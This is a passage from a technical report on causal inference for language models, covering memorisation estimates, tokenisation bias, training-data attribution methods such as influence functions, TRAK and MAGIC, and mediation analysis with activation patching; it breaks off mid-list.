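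The calculation covers one small step towards the teacher's exact outputs. Real students are trained for many steps, and only on sampled, filtered text, so the calculation makes the explanation credible but doesn't prove that it accounts for the owls. Comparing different commercial models doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights either, because they may also differ in architecture and pretraining data. Cloud and colleagues addressed this by experimenting with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained a student without any digit images or labels, only to match some of the teacher's outputs that don't represent digits, on images of random noise. It still recognised more than half of the test digits. A student with the same architecture but different initial weights did not acquire the ability.

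## Natural experiments in completed training runs

Every experiment so far has needed some new training, which is often too expensive for a large model. But a finished run may already contain a natural experiment, which is a comparison where some feature of the run assigned the treatment in a way that is nearly as good as random. For example, if the developers shuffled the training data, the shuffle randomly determined which texts they used early in training, which they used late and which they held back for testing.

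### Seen and unseen text

One use of this idea is to measure memorisation, which is how much training on a text improves the model's predictions of that text. A high probability for a passage doesn't establish memorisation, because the passage may simply be easy to predict. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) use difference-in-differences, a method from economics, to estimate how well the model would have predicted a passage if it hadn't trained on it. They compare the improvement on passages the model trained on with the improvement on held-out passages over the same part of the run.

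Let g be the step at which the model trained on a batch of passages, and c a later checkpoint. Let S be the mean log-probability of those passages and U the mean log-probability of the unseen ones. The estimate is

effect at c = [S(c) − S(g − 1)] − [U(c) − U(g − 1)]

Suppose the log-probability of the seen passages rises by 0.6 nats between the two checkpoints and that of the unseen passages rises by 0.2. (A rise of 1 nat makes a passage about 2.7 times as probable.) The rise for the unseen passages indicates how much the model learned from everything else, so exposure accounts for 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 nats, which makes the seen passages about 1.5 times as probable as they would have been without it.

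This calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without exposure the seen passages would have improved as much as the unseen ones. Suppose the seen batch contained more code, and the model was improving faster on code than on other text. If the seen passages would have improved by 0.35 nats anyway, the true effect is 0.25, and the estimate of 0.4 is too high by 0.15, the difference between the two trends. If they would instead have improved by only 0.05, the true effect is 0.55 and the estimate is too low. Scoring more passages of the same kinds wouldn't remove either error. Researchers can check whether the two groups improved at the same rate before step g, but the rates could still diverge afterwards.

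The method also assumes no anticipation, meaning that exposure has no effect before it happens. This assumption can fail in economics because people often react to a new law before it takes effect. It is safe for a training run because a batch can't affect weights saved before the model trained on it.

A simpler method subtracts U(c) from S(c) and ignores the earlier checkpoint. It is valid if the seen and unseen passages are random samples of the same text, but not if, for example, developers removed duplicates from the training set and left them in the held-out set. Difference-in-differences allows one group to be harder than the other, provided that the gap would have stayed constant without training on the seen passages. It is also usually more precise. With n passages in a group, each with variance σ², the group adds σ²/n to the variance of the simple estimate and 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n to that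 of difference-in-differences, where ρ is the correlation between a passage's scores at the two checkpoints. ρ should be high, because passages that are hard at one checkpoint tend to be hard at the next. If ρ is 0.9, difference-in-differences has a fifth of the variance of the simple estimate.

*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) uses the simpler comparison to study a legal question, whether giving documents extra weight in training makes a model memorise them. The New York Times has alleged in court that developers gave its articles extra weight. The paper looks at Wikipedia articles that had been randomly split between training and test data, and suggests that developers could also randomly hold out part of their later training data.

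These methods need examples that the treatment did not affect. Studies of memorisation have them because training on a passage mainly affects how well the model predicts that passage. Any general lessons improve predictions of seen and unseen text alike, so they cancel out when the two are compared. A change in how much a model flatters its users can't be studied this way within the run, because the same altered weights produce every answer.

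### Memorisation in Pythia

Lesci and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. They scored 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers treated all the data a model was trained on between two checkpoints as a single batch.

Larger models memorised more text right after exposure and retained more of it. No effect lasted in the smallest model, and the average effect in the others levelled off about 25,000 steps after exposure. By the end of the first pass through the data, at about step 95,000, many batches had no detectable effect, and the most recent batches had the largest effects. Lesci and colleagues therefore advise developers to train early on text they don't want the model to memorise. An earlier study of Pythia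 found no difference between early and late text. Lesci and colleagues attribute that result to the study's different measure and statistical methods.

They also suggest that the learning rate plays a role. In Pythia, it rises during a short warm-up and then gradually falls, and immediate memorisation followed the same pattern. They think large updates store a new passage strongly but overwrite older ones, while the small updates near the end leave earlier learning intact. Because the data was shuffled, the results are good evidence that a passage's position in training affects how well the model retains it. They don't isolate the effect of the learning rate, which wasn't assigned at random. It fell as each model became better trained, so either change could explain the pattern. Runs with different learning-rate schedules could separate the two.

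The pattern of memorisation was similar across most sizes. The 410-million-parameter model's results had a correlation of 0.80 with those of the 12-billion-parameter model, so a smaller model could help developers predict which parts of the data a larger one will memorise. For the 70-million-parameter model, the correlation was only 0.24.

A batch with no detectable effect may still have a small one, since each estimate rested on only about 100 training passages. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) used 40,000 samples and found that the order of the text in Pythia's first 70,000 training steps was still detectable after another 70,000 steps, more clearly in larger models. By then the models had begun a second pass through the data and had been trained on some of the text again, so this isn't a pure test of how long the effects of earlier training last.

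*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured the effect of a single exposure. It inserted documents that OLMo 2 had never read into further training, once each, and paired each one with a held-out document. Over 4,832 pairs, exposure added 0.022 nats per token (95% interval 0.021 to 0.023), which raises the probability of each token by about 2%. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. The average effect is well established, but comparing a single pair would point the wrong way about one time in seven.

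### Strings on either side of a vocabulary cutoff

An arbitrary cutoff can also create a natural experiment. Before training, developers build a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text. Each join adds one token to the vocabulary, and the process stops when the vocabulary reaches a preset size, such as 32,000. The model processes "hello" as one token if it enters the vocabulary before then, and otherwise in pieces, such as "he" and "llo".

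Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, asked how inclusion in the vocabulary changes the probability a model gives to the same characters. A perfect model would give them the same probability either way. Comparing all included strings with all excluded ones would be misleading because the included ones are generally more common. But the strings ranked 31,990th and 32,010th are about equally common, and only the chosen vocabulary size puts one inside and the other outside. Regression discontinuity estimates the effect from strings close to such a cutoff:

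Y = a + b(r/1,000) + ψW + error

Y is a string's mean log-probability across the contexts in which it occurs, r is its rank, and W is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest. The coefficient b captures gradual change with rank, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff. If log-probability fell by 0.1 nats per 1,000 ranks, comparing the 5,000 strings on each side without adjusting for rank would include 0.5 nats of that decline in the estimated effect of inclusion.

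Identifying the causal effect requires continuity, meaning that average potential outcomes change smoothly with rank across the cutoff. This is plausible here because the developers fix the vocabulary size beforehand, without regard to which strings fall near the limit. The assumption would fail if another rule for handling strings also took effect at rank 32,000.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the estimated log-probability at the cutoff was −7.72 for strings in the vocabulary and −10.60 for those outside. Inclusion in the vocabulary therefore made a string's characters more than 17 times as probable, a difference of 2.88 nats. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. The estimate for the smaller model was unstable with fewer than 500 strings on each side of the cutoff but stable with at least 1,000. The researchers used the same seed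 throughout, so the results don't show how much the effect varies between training runs.

Lesci and colleagues had to train new models for this study because developers of open models generally don't publish the strings that would have entered a larger vocabulary. Without that list, researchers can't compare strings that missed the cutoff with strings that made it. The team ranked 320,000 strings, then cut the list off to form the vocabulary. A developer who kept such a list could apply the method to a finished model without retraining.

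The estimate of 2.88 nats applies to strings ranked near 32,000. It doesn't directly give the effect of removing a very common word from the vocabulary, or of adding a technical term that would have ranked 200,000th. Feng and Hu (2024) point out in *Identifying average causal effect in regression discontinuity design with auxiliary data* that most work on this method estimates the effect at the threshold and leaves effects elsewhere largely unaddressed.

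Lesci and colleagues think their result also holds further from the cutoff, because log-probability hardly changed with rank on either side. This supports modest extrapolation, but the vocabulary includes all the common strings and none of the rare ones. The flat trend among included strings therefore doesn't show what their log-probabilities would have been if they had been excluded. The effect also appears to change with rank. It was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000, where the strings at the cutoff are more common, and similar at 32,000 and 128,000. Applying the 2.88 nats to very common strings would therefore probably overstate the effect, while applying it to rarer ones seems safer. The comparison between vocabulary sizes is imperfect because each size required a separate model.

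### Adjusting for measured differences

For some questions, there is no shuffle or cutoff to use. For example, nobody randomised how often "Paris" and "France" appear together in Wikipedia. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate how such counts affect a model's answers. They drew a causal graph of the counts' assumed causes and effects, and used the back-door criterion to find variables that block every path by which a common cause could link the counts to the answers. They then adjusted for those variables using the adjustment formula from the first section of this report.

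The models complete sentences such as "Safari is a product of ...". Safari's most frequent partner in the training text is Apple, which appears in the same sentence 269 times, followed by Google, with 256. The researchers compared how often models answered with the most frequent partner and with the runner-up, adjusting for the number of shared sentences in five broad bands. They also included sentences with a different meaning, such as "Safari was sold to ...", to test whether models gave the same answer regardless of the question.

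They tested two other shortcuts in similar ways. A model might choose the answer that most often appears with a particular wording, whatever the subject, or it might repeat an answer from a sentence that appears word for word in its training data. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points. ALBERT and RoBERTa are models related to BERT, and the researchers trained their own copy of RoBERTa on BERT's data.

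| Model | Most frequent partner of the subject | Most frequent answer with the wording | Exact sentence in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Average of 25 BERT-base models with different seeds | 17.8 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 16.5 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.8 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The 25 seeds gave similar estimates for the first shortcut, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so random variation in training is not a serious concern for BERT. Hidden confounding is a serious concern, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

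For the first column, an obvious candidate is how common each answer is in the whole training text. A common name is likely to be the most frequent partner of many subjects, and a model may prefer common names whatever the subject. Suppose a model completes every sentence about a television programme's original network with "BBC". If the BBC is the most frequent partner of 24% of the programmes and the runner-up for 6%, the estimated effect is 18 points, almost the same as BERT-base's. Yet changing how often any one programme appears with the BBC would not change any of the model's answers. Adjusting for the number of shared sentences would not correct the estimate if the same percentages held in every band.

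The untrained models that the study used as a control showed almost no effect, but they hadn't learned which names are common either, so they don't address this problem. The results for separate kinds of fact are more reassuring. For capital cities, the average effect across the 25 BERT models was 58 points. A model that ignored the city and always gave the same country could produce this only if that country was the most frequent partner of more than half the cities. Overall frequency therefore seems unlikely to explain everything, but it could account for much of the average. The training text is available, so researchers could count how often each answer appears and adjust for that too.

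A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a confounder that can't be measured would have to be to account for the estimated effect. Elazar and colleagues left this analysis to later work. Retraining experiments by Nadkarni and colleagues make it likely that co-occurrence has some effect, but they used different models, so they can't confirm these percentages.

### Models with undisclosed training data

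Outsiders often don't know what commercial models were trained on, so they look for something that predicts it, such as a date. A model can't have trained on benchmark questions released after its training data was collected. Comparing models whose data collection ended before the benchmark's release with those whose collection ended after it might therefore show how much leaked questions raise scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined this design with 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model was too recent to serve as a clean comparison, so the design couldn't estimate the effect.

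Comparing results from before and after the date can also mislead if the two periods differ in other ways. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on forecasting tasks from before and after the stated end of its training data. It succeeded on 74.4% of the earlier tasks and 72.8% of the later ones, a difference of 1.6 points with an interval from −5.3 to 8.5. But the periods also differed in the number of research papers and perhaps in difficulty. According to the paper, the interval therefore can't limit the size of any effect of contamination, which could be larger than 8.5 points if the earlier tasks were harder.

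*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) tested whether including a book in Books3, a collection of pirated books, made commercial models better at filling in a missing name in a passage from it. Comparing included books with excluded ones could mislead, because famous books may be both more likely to appear in Books3 and easier for a model to recognise from other sources. The study therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing whether something receives the treatment, here inclusion in Books3. The instrument was the pattern of publication years in Books3. In a sample of 12,916 books, the study found that inclusion improved accuracy, especially for less popular books.

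This inference assumes that, once the analysis has accounted for other differences, publication year affects the outcome only through whether a book is in Books3. The assumption would fail if, for example, books from the years that Books3 covers best also had more online reviews and summaries naming their characters. Matthew Sag argues in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that the study's reported gains of about 21% to 23% in some models are an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. His objection to the definition matters most for claims about the books' commercial value, because recalling a character's name is a poor measure of general ability. It is less damaging to the narrower claim that the models learned from the books' text, because recalling names is a reasonable test of that.

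## Estimating the influence of training examples

Natural experiments can give the average effect of training on a batch of text, but they don't identify which of a billion documents contributed most to a particular answer. Researchers try to answer that question with attribution scores. An attribution score estimates how much one training example changed a given model output. Most scores aim at the change that would follow if developers removed the example and trained the model again. Let θ be the weights after training on all the data, θ₋z the weights after training without example z, and f the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. The effect of removing z is

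f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

Measuring each training example's influence directly requires retraining the model once per example, so researchers look for ways to estimate it from far fewer runs, ideally one.

### The influence-function approximation

The classical shortcut, the influence function, comes from statistics. Suppose training finds the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples, L(θ). Removing z has the same effect as adding a term ε × loss(z) to this average and setting ε to −1/n, which cancels z's contribution. Whatever the value of ε, the gradient is zero at the minimum:

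∇L(θ) + ε∇loss(z) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H(dθ/dε) + ∇loss(z) = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The weights therefore change at the rate −H⁻¹∇loss(z) as ε increases. Going from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n moves them by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇loss(z), and the output changes by about

(1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(z)

The last factor, ∇loss(z), is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. Training on z keeps the weights from moving that way, so they shift in that direction when z is removed. H⁻¹ determines how far they shift, which is less in directions where the average loss rises steeply and more where it is nearly flat. The factor ∇fᵀ converts this shift into a change in the output, and 1/n appears because z contributes one nth of the average loss. Once ∇fᵀH⁻¹ has been calculated for an output, scoring another example only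 requires computing that example's gradient and multiplying the two.

### A worked example with four numbers

For example, a model with a single weight, θ, can estimate the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the average of ½(θ − x)². Training gives θ = 4. The output is θ itself, so ∇f = 1, and the second derivative of the loss is 1 for every number, so H = 1. The gradient of the loss for a number x is θ − x, which is −6 for 10. The formula predicts that removing 10 will change the mean by ¼ × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5. The predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of the individual predictions.

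| Removed | Predicted mean | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 |
| 3 and 10 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The predictions are too small because the formula divides by 4 even though fewer numbers remain. When k of n numbers are removed, the exact change is the sum of their gradients divided by n − k, so the formula predicts only (n − k)/n of it. With four numbers, it predicts three quarters of the change when one is removed and half when two are. The shortfall is negligible for one example in a million, but it is 20% for a fifth of the data. The formula also underestimates the change in larger models because H still includes the curvature from the removed examples. Without those examples, the loss is flatter in the directions they constrained, so the weights move further than predicted.

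Groups are especially difficult because the effect of removing one example can depend on which others are present. While 10 is present, 3 is below the mean, so removing it raises the mean. Once 10 has been removed, the mean is 2, and removing 3 lowers it to 1.5. No single score for 3 can have the right sign in both cases. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that choosing a group by taking the highest-scoring examples ignores these interactions. In language models, the most common interaction is probably redundancy. Two documents that teach the same fact may each have a score of zero, and adding the scores wrongly predicts that removing both will change nothing.

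Removing an example can also change the result by a different amount than adding a second copy. Adding another 10 would raise the mean by 1.2, to 5.2, while removing the only 10 would lower it by 2. The formula gives 1.5 for both. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, therefore distinguish between removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing the whole data mixture, and argue that an estimate for one doesn't justify conclusions about another. They add that the documents that helped a model most in the past may not be the best to give it next, because it may already have learned what they contain.

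### Methods for neural networks

The formula is impractical to apply directly to a large network. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries. Training also usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. The loss is non-convex, so it can have many separate minima, and a new run may end with quite different weights. Researchers have responded in three main ways.

Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimate the effects from real retraining instead of the formula. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output, and fit a regression that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. Each example's coefficient is its score. In the case of the four numbers, fitting a regression without a constant term to the means of all six pairs gives each number a coefficient of half its value.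 The regression correctly predicts that removing 3 and 10 leaves a mean of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. But it predicts 8 instead of 4 for the full set, so a datamodel is most reliable for subsets of about the size used to fit it. The main drawback is that a regression with one coefficient per training example needs a very large number of training runs.

A second approach keeps the formula and approximates H. EK-FAC does this separately for each layer of the network. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues published in 2023, uses random projection to compress each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. It then applies a version of the influence formula to the compressed gradients and can average the results over several trained models. Once researchers have stored the compressed gradients, scoring another output takes little computation.

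The third approach differentiates through the training run itself. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each example a weight that multiplies its loss, so that 1 means normal training and 0 means removal. Each update depends on the weights of the examples in its batch and on the state left by the previous update. The algorithm starts from the final output and works backwards through the updates. At each one, it calculates how much the batch's weights affected the next state, and passes the remaining sensitivity back to the previous update. Summed over all updates, this gives the exact derivative of the output with respect to every example's weight, without inverting H or assuming that training reached a minimum.

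The derivative is exact, but the prediction for removal still extends a straight line from a weight of 1 to a weight of 0. For the four numbers, the prediction would again be 2.5. The method also requires smooth training, in which a small change in an example's weight produces a controlled change in the result. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and using the result as the starting model. However, the method then doesn't measure the influence of data from those first steps.

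In practice, MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute for each output as training the model does. For a single output of a small image classifier, it took 15 minutes on one processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. For thousands of outputs, MAGIC is the slowest of the three, because the compute it needs grows with each output while the compute the others need hardly changes.

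### Checking the predictions against retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers calculate it for one output as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share, such as 1%.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record the output.
3. Predict the same outputs by adding up the attribution scores of the missing examples.
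4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Researchers then average the scores over many outputs. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It scored 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a Google language model, fine-tuned on instructions. The existing methods they tested reached about 0.25 on the first task and did no better than guessing on the second.

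Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, looked for a version that needs less computation. One backward pass through training can measure the influence of the training examples on any single weighted combination of outputs. Their method, SPELL, measures the influence on a limited number of combinations and uses the results to estimate the influence on each separate output. The table gives the average LDS over 500 outputs for a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple stories.

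| Model | Method | Backward passes | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Image classifier | SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Image classifier | SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Language model | MAGIC | 500 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Language model | SPELL | 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Language model | SPELL | 50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Near-perfect prediction is therefore possible, but so far it takes too much computation for most uses. The language-model results also cover only a short fine-tuning stage. Estimating the influence of pretraining data in the same way would require differentiating through a far longer run.

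A high LDS doesn't rule out serious errors, because the LDS depends only on how the predictions are ranked. If we remove each possible pair from the four numbers in turn, the influence formula always predicts exactly half the true change. The ranking is still perfect, so the LDS is 1. Ilyas and Engstrom found this kind of error in practice, where predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's predictions were close to the actual losses.

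The subsets are also random, while someone investigating a behaviour usually wants to remove the examples with the highest scores. A random 1% of the data is mostly ordinary examples, and the errors in their scores may partly cancel out, but the highest-scoring 1% will include examples that are there only because their scores were overestimated. It may also include many documents with similar content, where adding up individual effects is least reliable. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining is therefore a separate test, and closer to what an investigator needs.

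### One model or the average of many

The high scores for MAGIC also depend on fixing every random choice in training. Ilyas and Engstrom explain why by dividing the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A method's expected error, averaged over training runs on the same data, has two parts. The first is its error in predicting the average run, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variation between runs, which no method can predict from the data.

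This variation can easily hide the effect of a single example. Suppose removing a document raises the loss on a question by 0.01, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half the size of the effect would take 200 runs with the document and 200 without it. A method could therefore estimate the average effect perfectly and still appear to fail when checked against one retrained model.

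With the seed fixed, the question becomes what this particular model would have done with different training data. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that this is often what people want to know, and it is the relevant question when investigating a model already in use. A developer choosing data for the next model needs the average effect instead. Researchers can estimate that by averaging single-model results over many seeds, but they can't recover the effect on one model from the average.

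The single-model approach also specifies exactly what to hold fixed when a document is removed. The example's weight becomes zero, and every other example stays in the same batch. This is one reasonable definition among several, since real developers would probably replace the document with other text. Rounding differences also make it hard to reproduce at scale. *GUDA* (2026), which concerns groups of training images for image generators, makes a more limited claim. It defines its counterfactual as a comparison between models trained with and without a group, and explicitly does not treat it as a causal counterfactual for an individual case.

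Practical approximations that use only the finished network may not measure even the average effect of retraining. In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that influence estimates for neural networks often match retraining poorly. The estimates often do match the result of starting from the trained weights and raising the loss on one example, with a penalty for changing the network's predictions on the training data or moving far from its current weights. This result indicates how the finished network depends on what it learned from the example. A new run without the example might have learned the same thing from other documents, so a document can have a large score of this kind but a small effect when removed.

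In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose estimating how a change to the data would alter the whole distribution of outputs across training runs. An example can change this distribution without changing its mean. For instance, a set of documents might leave average flattery at 40% but split a narrow range of results into two clusters, near 10% and 70%. A score for the average effect would be zero, but a developer training one model would face a much greater risk of getting a very flattering one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also show that influence functions arise as a limit of differentiating through training, without the usual assumption that the loss is convex. This gives the formula a better theoretical basis for neural networks, but it doesn't remove the errors from approximating H or from adding up effects over a large group.

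### Finding the source of a fact

Language models pose a further problem, because the relevant part of a document may be only a few words long. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function. Because the model could have learned these facts only from the fine-tuning documents that contained them, the researchers knew which documents an attribution method should find. They measured recall, the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top *n*, where *n* is the number of documents it should have found.

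When one document taught each fact, TRAK's recall was about 0.9. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it fell below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. BM25, which only compares words, did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss used for the gradients. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, then

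gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds are −log[p/(1 − p)]. When the model has learned a fact well and predicts its key word with a probability of 0.99, the usual loss shrinks that word's gradient a hundredfold. Less predictable but irrelevant words then dominate the document's score. The researchers removed the factor of 1 − p and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading formats, these two changes raised the recall of a simple gradient comparison from 0.01 to 1.00. Either change alone raised it to only about a third.

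Recall is based on whether the retrieved documents contain the fact, not on the effect of removing them. If 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting one might make almost no difference, so a perfect estimate of individual removal effects might rank all 50 quite low. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be accurate estimates of removal effects.

Yu and colleagues also ran the more relevant test. Using an existing benchmark of facts, they removed the top-ranked documents, retrained with eight seeds and measured the drop in factual accuracy. When they removed the most documents, the drop was 8% with ordinary TRAK scores and 40% with the log-odds version. With EK-FAC, making both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%. This is good evidence that the revised scores find groups of documents that matter for facts. The main tests used single-token answers, so it is uncertain how well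 the scores would work for a habit such as flattery, which appears over a whole response and may have many sources.

Toxic language has more scattered sources. Matlin and colleagues' position paper describes an experiment in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to rank the documents in a small model's pretraining data by their influence on toxic output. According to Matlin and colleagues, removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model substantially worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had combined signals from local toxic passages, common function words and odd isolated tokens. When Coalson and colleagues corrected for this and penalised the most suspect 2% of tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

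The second experiment shows that the selected tokens are useful for controlling toxicity, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the original toxicity. Penalising a token teaches the model to avoid it, whereas removing it only stops the model from learning it. As Matlin and colleagues note, the larger models used the same selected tokens from the same corpus, so the result doesn't show that what made those tokens harmful can be recognised in new data.

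### Social reasoning in OLMo 3

Researchers now apply attribution methods to the pretraining data of models with billions of parameters, but checking the results by retraining has lagged behind. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked which kinds of text support different abilities in OLMo3-7B, whose pretraining data is public. They sorted web documents into 576 categories by combining 24 topics with 24 formats, and scored a sample of 5.7 million documents. Each score measures how closely the update a document would cause in the model aligns with the update that would improve its benchmark answers. They averaged the scores within each category because they considered those for individual documents too noisy to interpret.

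SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, had a different pattern of scores from the other three benchmarks, which covered science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge. Across the 576 categories, its correlation with each of them was at most 0.22, while their correlations with one another were between 0.76 and 0.86. Text classified as customer support about literature had by far the highest score for SocialIQA and negative scores for the other three. Its high score may reflect short conversational text more than the subject of literature.

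The scores don't measure effects, so the researchers also tried unlearning, which means training the finished model to do badly on chosen documents. For each topic, they compared the damage from unlearning the top-scored documents with the damage from unlearning random documents on the same topic. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the page for the study's released files, gives the sizes of these sets as 200 and 1,000 documents. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost with the top-scored documents than with the random ones, as a median over 24 topics and three seeds, as reported on the project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*.

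| Benchmark | Additional loss (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science and technology knowledge (MMLU) | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social-science knowledge (MMLU) | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Science reasoning (ARC-Challenge) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only SocialIQA showed a clear effect in the expected direction. For science reasoning, unlearning the top-scored documents reduced performance slightly less than unlearning random ones.

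Even the SocialIQA result is weaker evidence about pretraining than it seems. An unlearning step moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the chosen documents, D. If the step has size η, the loss on the benchmark, B, changes by about

η ∇loss(B)ᵀ ∇loss(D)

This measures how closely the two gradients align, and the researchers had chosen the documents because their gradients aligned closely. Unlearning them should therefore tend to lower the benchmark score whether or not the model learned its social reasoning from them. Unlearning similar documents that were never in the training data might lower it just as much. A useful control would be to unlearn such documents with equally high scores by the same method.

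Matlin and colleagues did not test these attributions by removing the documents and retraining. Their position paper treats unlearning only as a way to screen candidates, and recommends retraining or continued pretraining from several checkpoints to test the effect of data. OLMo 3's data and checkpoints are public, so researchers could run a version of this test at moderate cost. They could repeat part of the pretraining without a high-scoring category and compare the result with runs that omit the same amount of text from a low-scoring one.

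## Mediation analysis inside a trained model

Mediation analysis examines what happens inside a trained model when it processes a prompt, whereas attribution scores concern the data that shaped the model. Researchers keep the weights fixed, change the prompt, and measure how much of the resulting change in the output passes through a chosen component. The change to the prompt is the cause, and the mediators are internal activations, such as the output of one attention head.

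### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a chatbot is more likely to endorse a mistaken claim if the user says they believe it. Let X be 1 if the prompt includes that statement of belief and 0 if it doesn't. Let M be the output of an attention head that responds to what the user believes, and let Y be the probability that the chatbot endorses the claim. M(x′) is the head's output on prompt x′. Y(x, M(x′)) is the probability of endorsement when the model processes prompt x with the head's output set to M(x′). The table gives invented values for the four combinations of x and x′.

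| | Head's output as without the belief, M(0) | Head's output as with the belief, M(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the belief (X = 0) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Prompt with the belief (X = 1) | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The total effect is the result of changing everything:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60

The natural direct effect is the result of changing the prompt while the head keeps its original output:

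Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10

The natural indirect effect is the result of changing only the head's output:

Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.40, which leaves 0.20 of the total unexplained. But the indirect effect has a second version, which starts from the prompt with the belief and takes the head's contribution away:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50

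With this version the two parts do add up to 0.60. The gap between 0.50 and 0.30 is the interaction:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)) = 0.20

The head's signal raises endorsement by 30 points when the rest of the model is processing the neutral prompt, and by 50 points when the rest is also processing the user's belief. The extra 20 points depend on both the signal and the rest of the model processing the belief. Perhaps a later component responds fully to the head only if another head has marked the claim as the user's own. The head carries half of the total effect if we measure it while the rest of the model processes the neutral prompt, and five sixths if we measure it while the rest processes the user's belief.

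Papers name these quantities differently, so it is worth checking the formula when comparing them. The 0.30 is Pearl's natural indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses that name for the 0.50 and calls the 0.30 the "pure" indirect effect.

### Activation patching

In medicine, nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)) for a patient. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, its value would be the patient's health after taking the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. In a neural network, researchers can produce this combination by activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with its value from another run:

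1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
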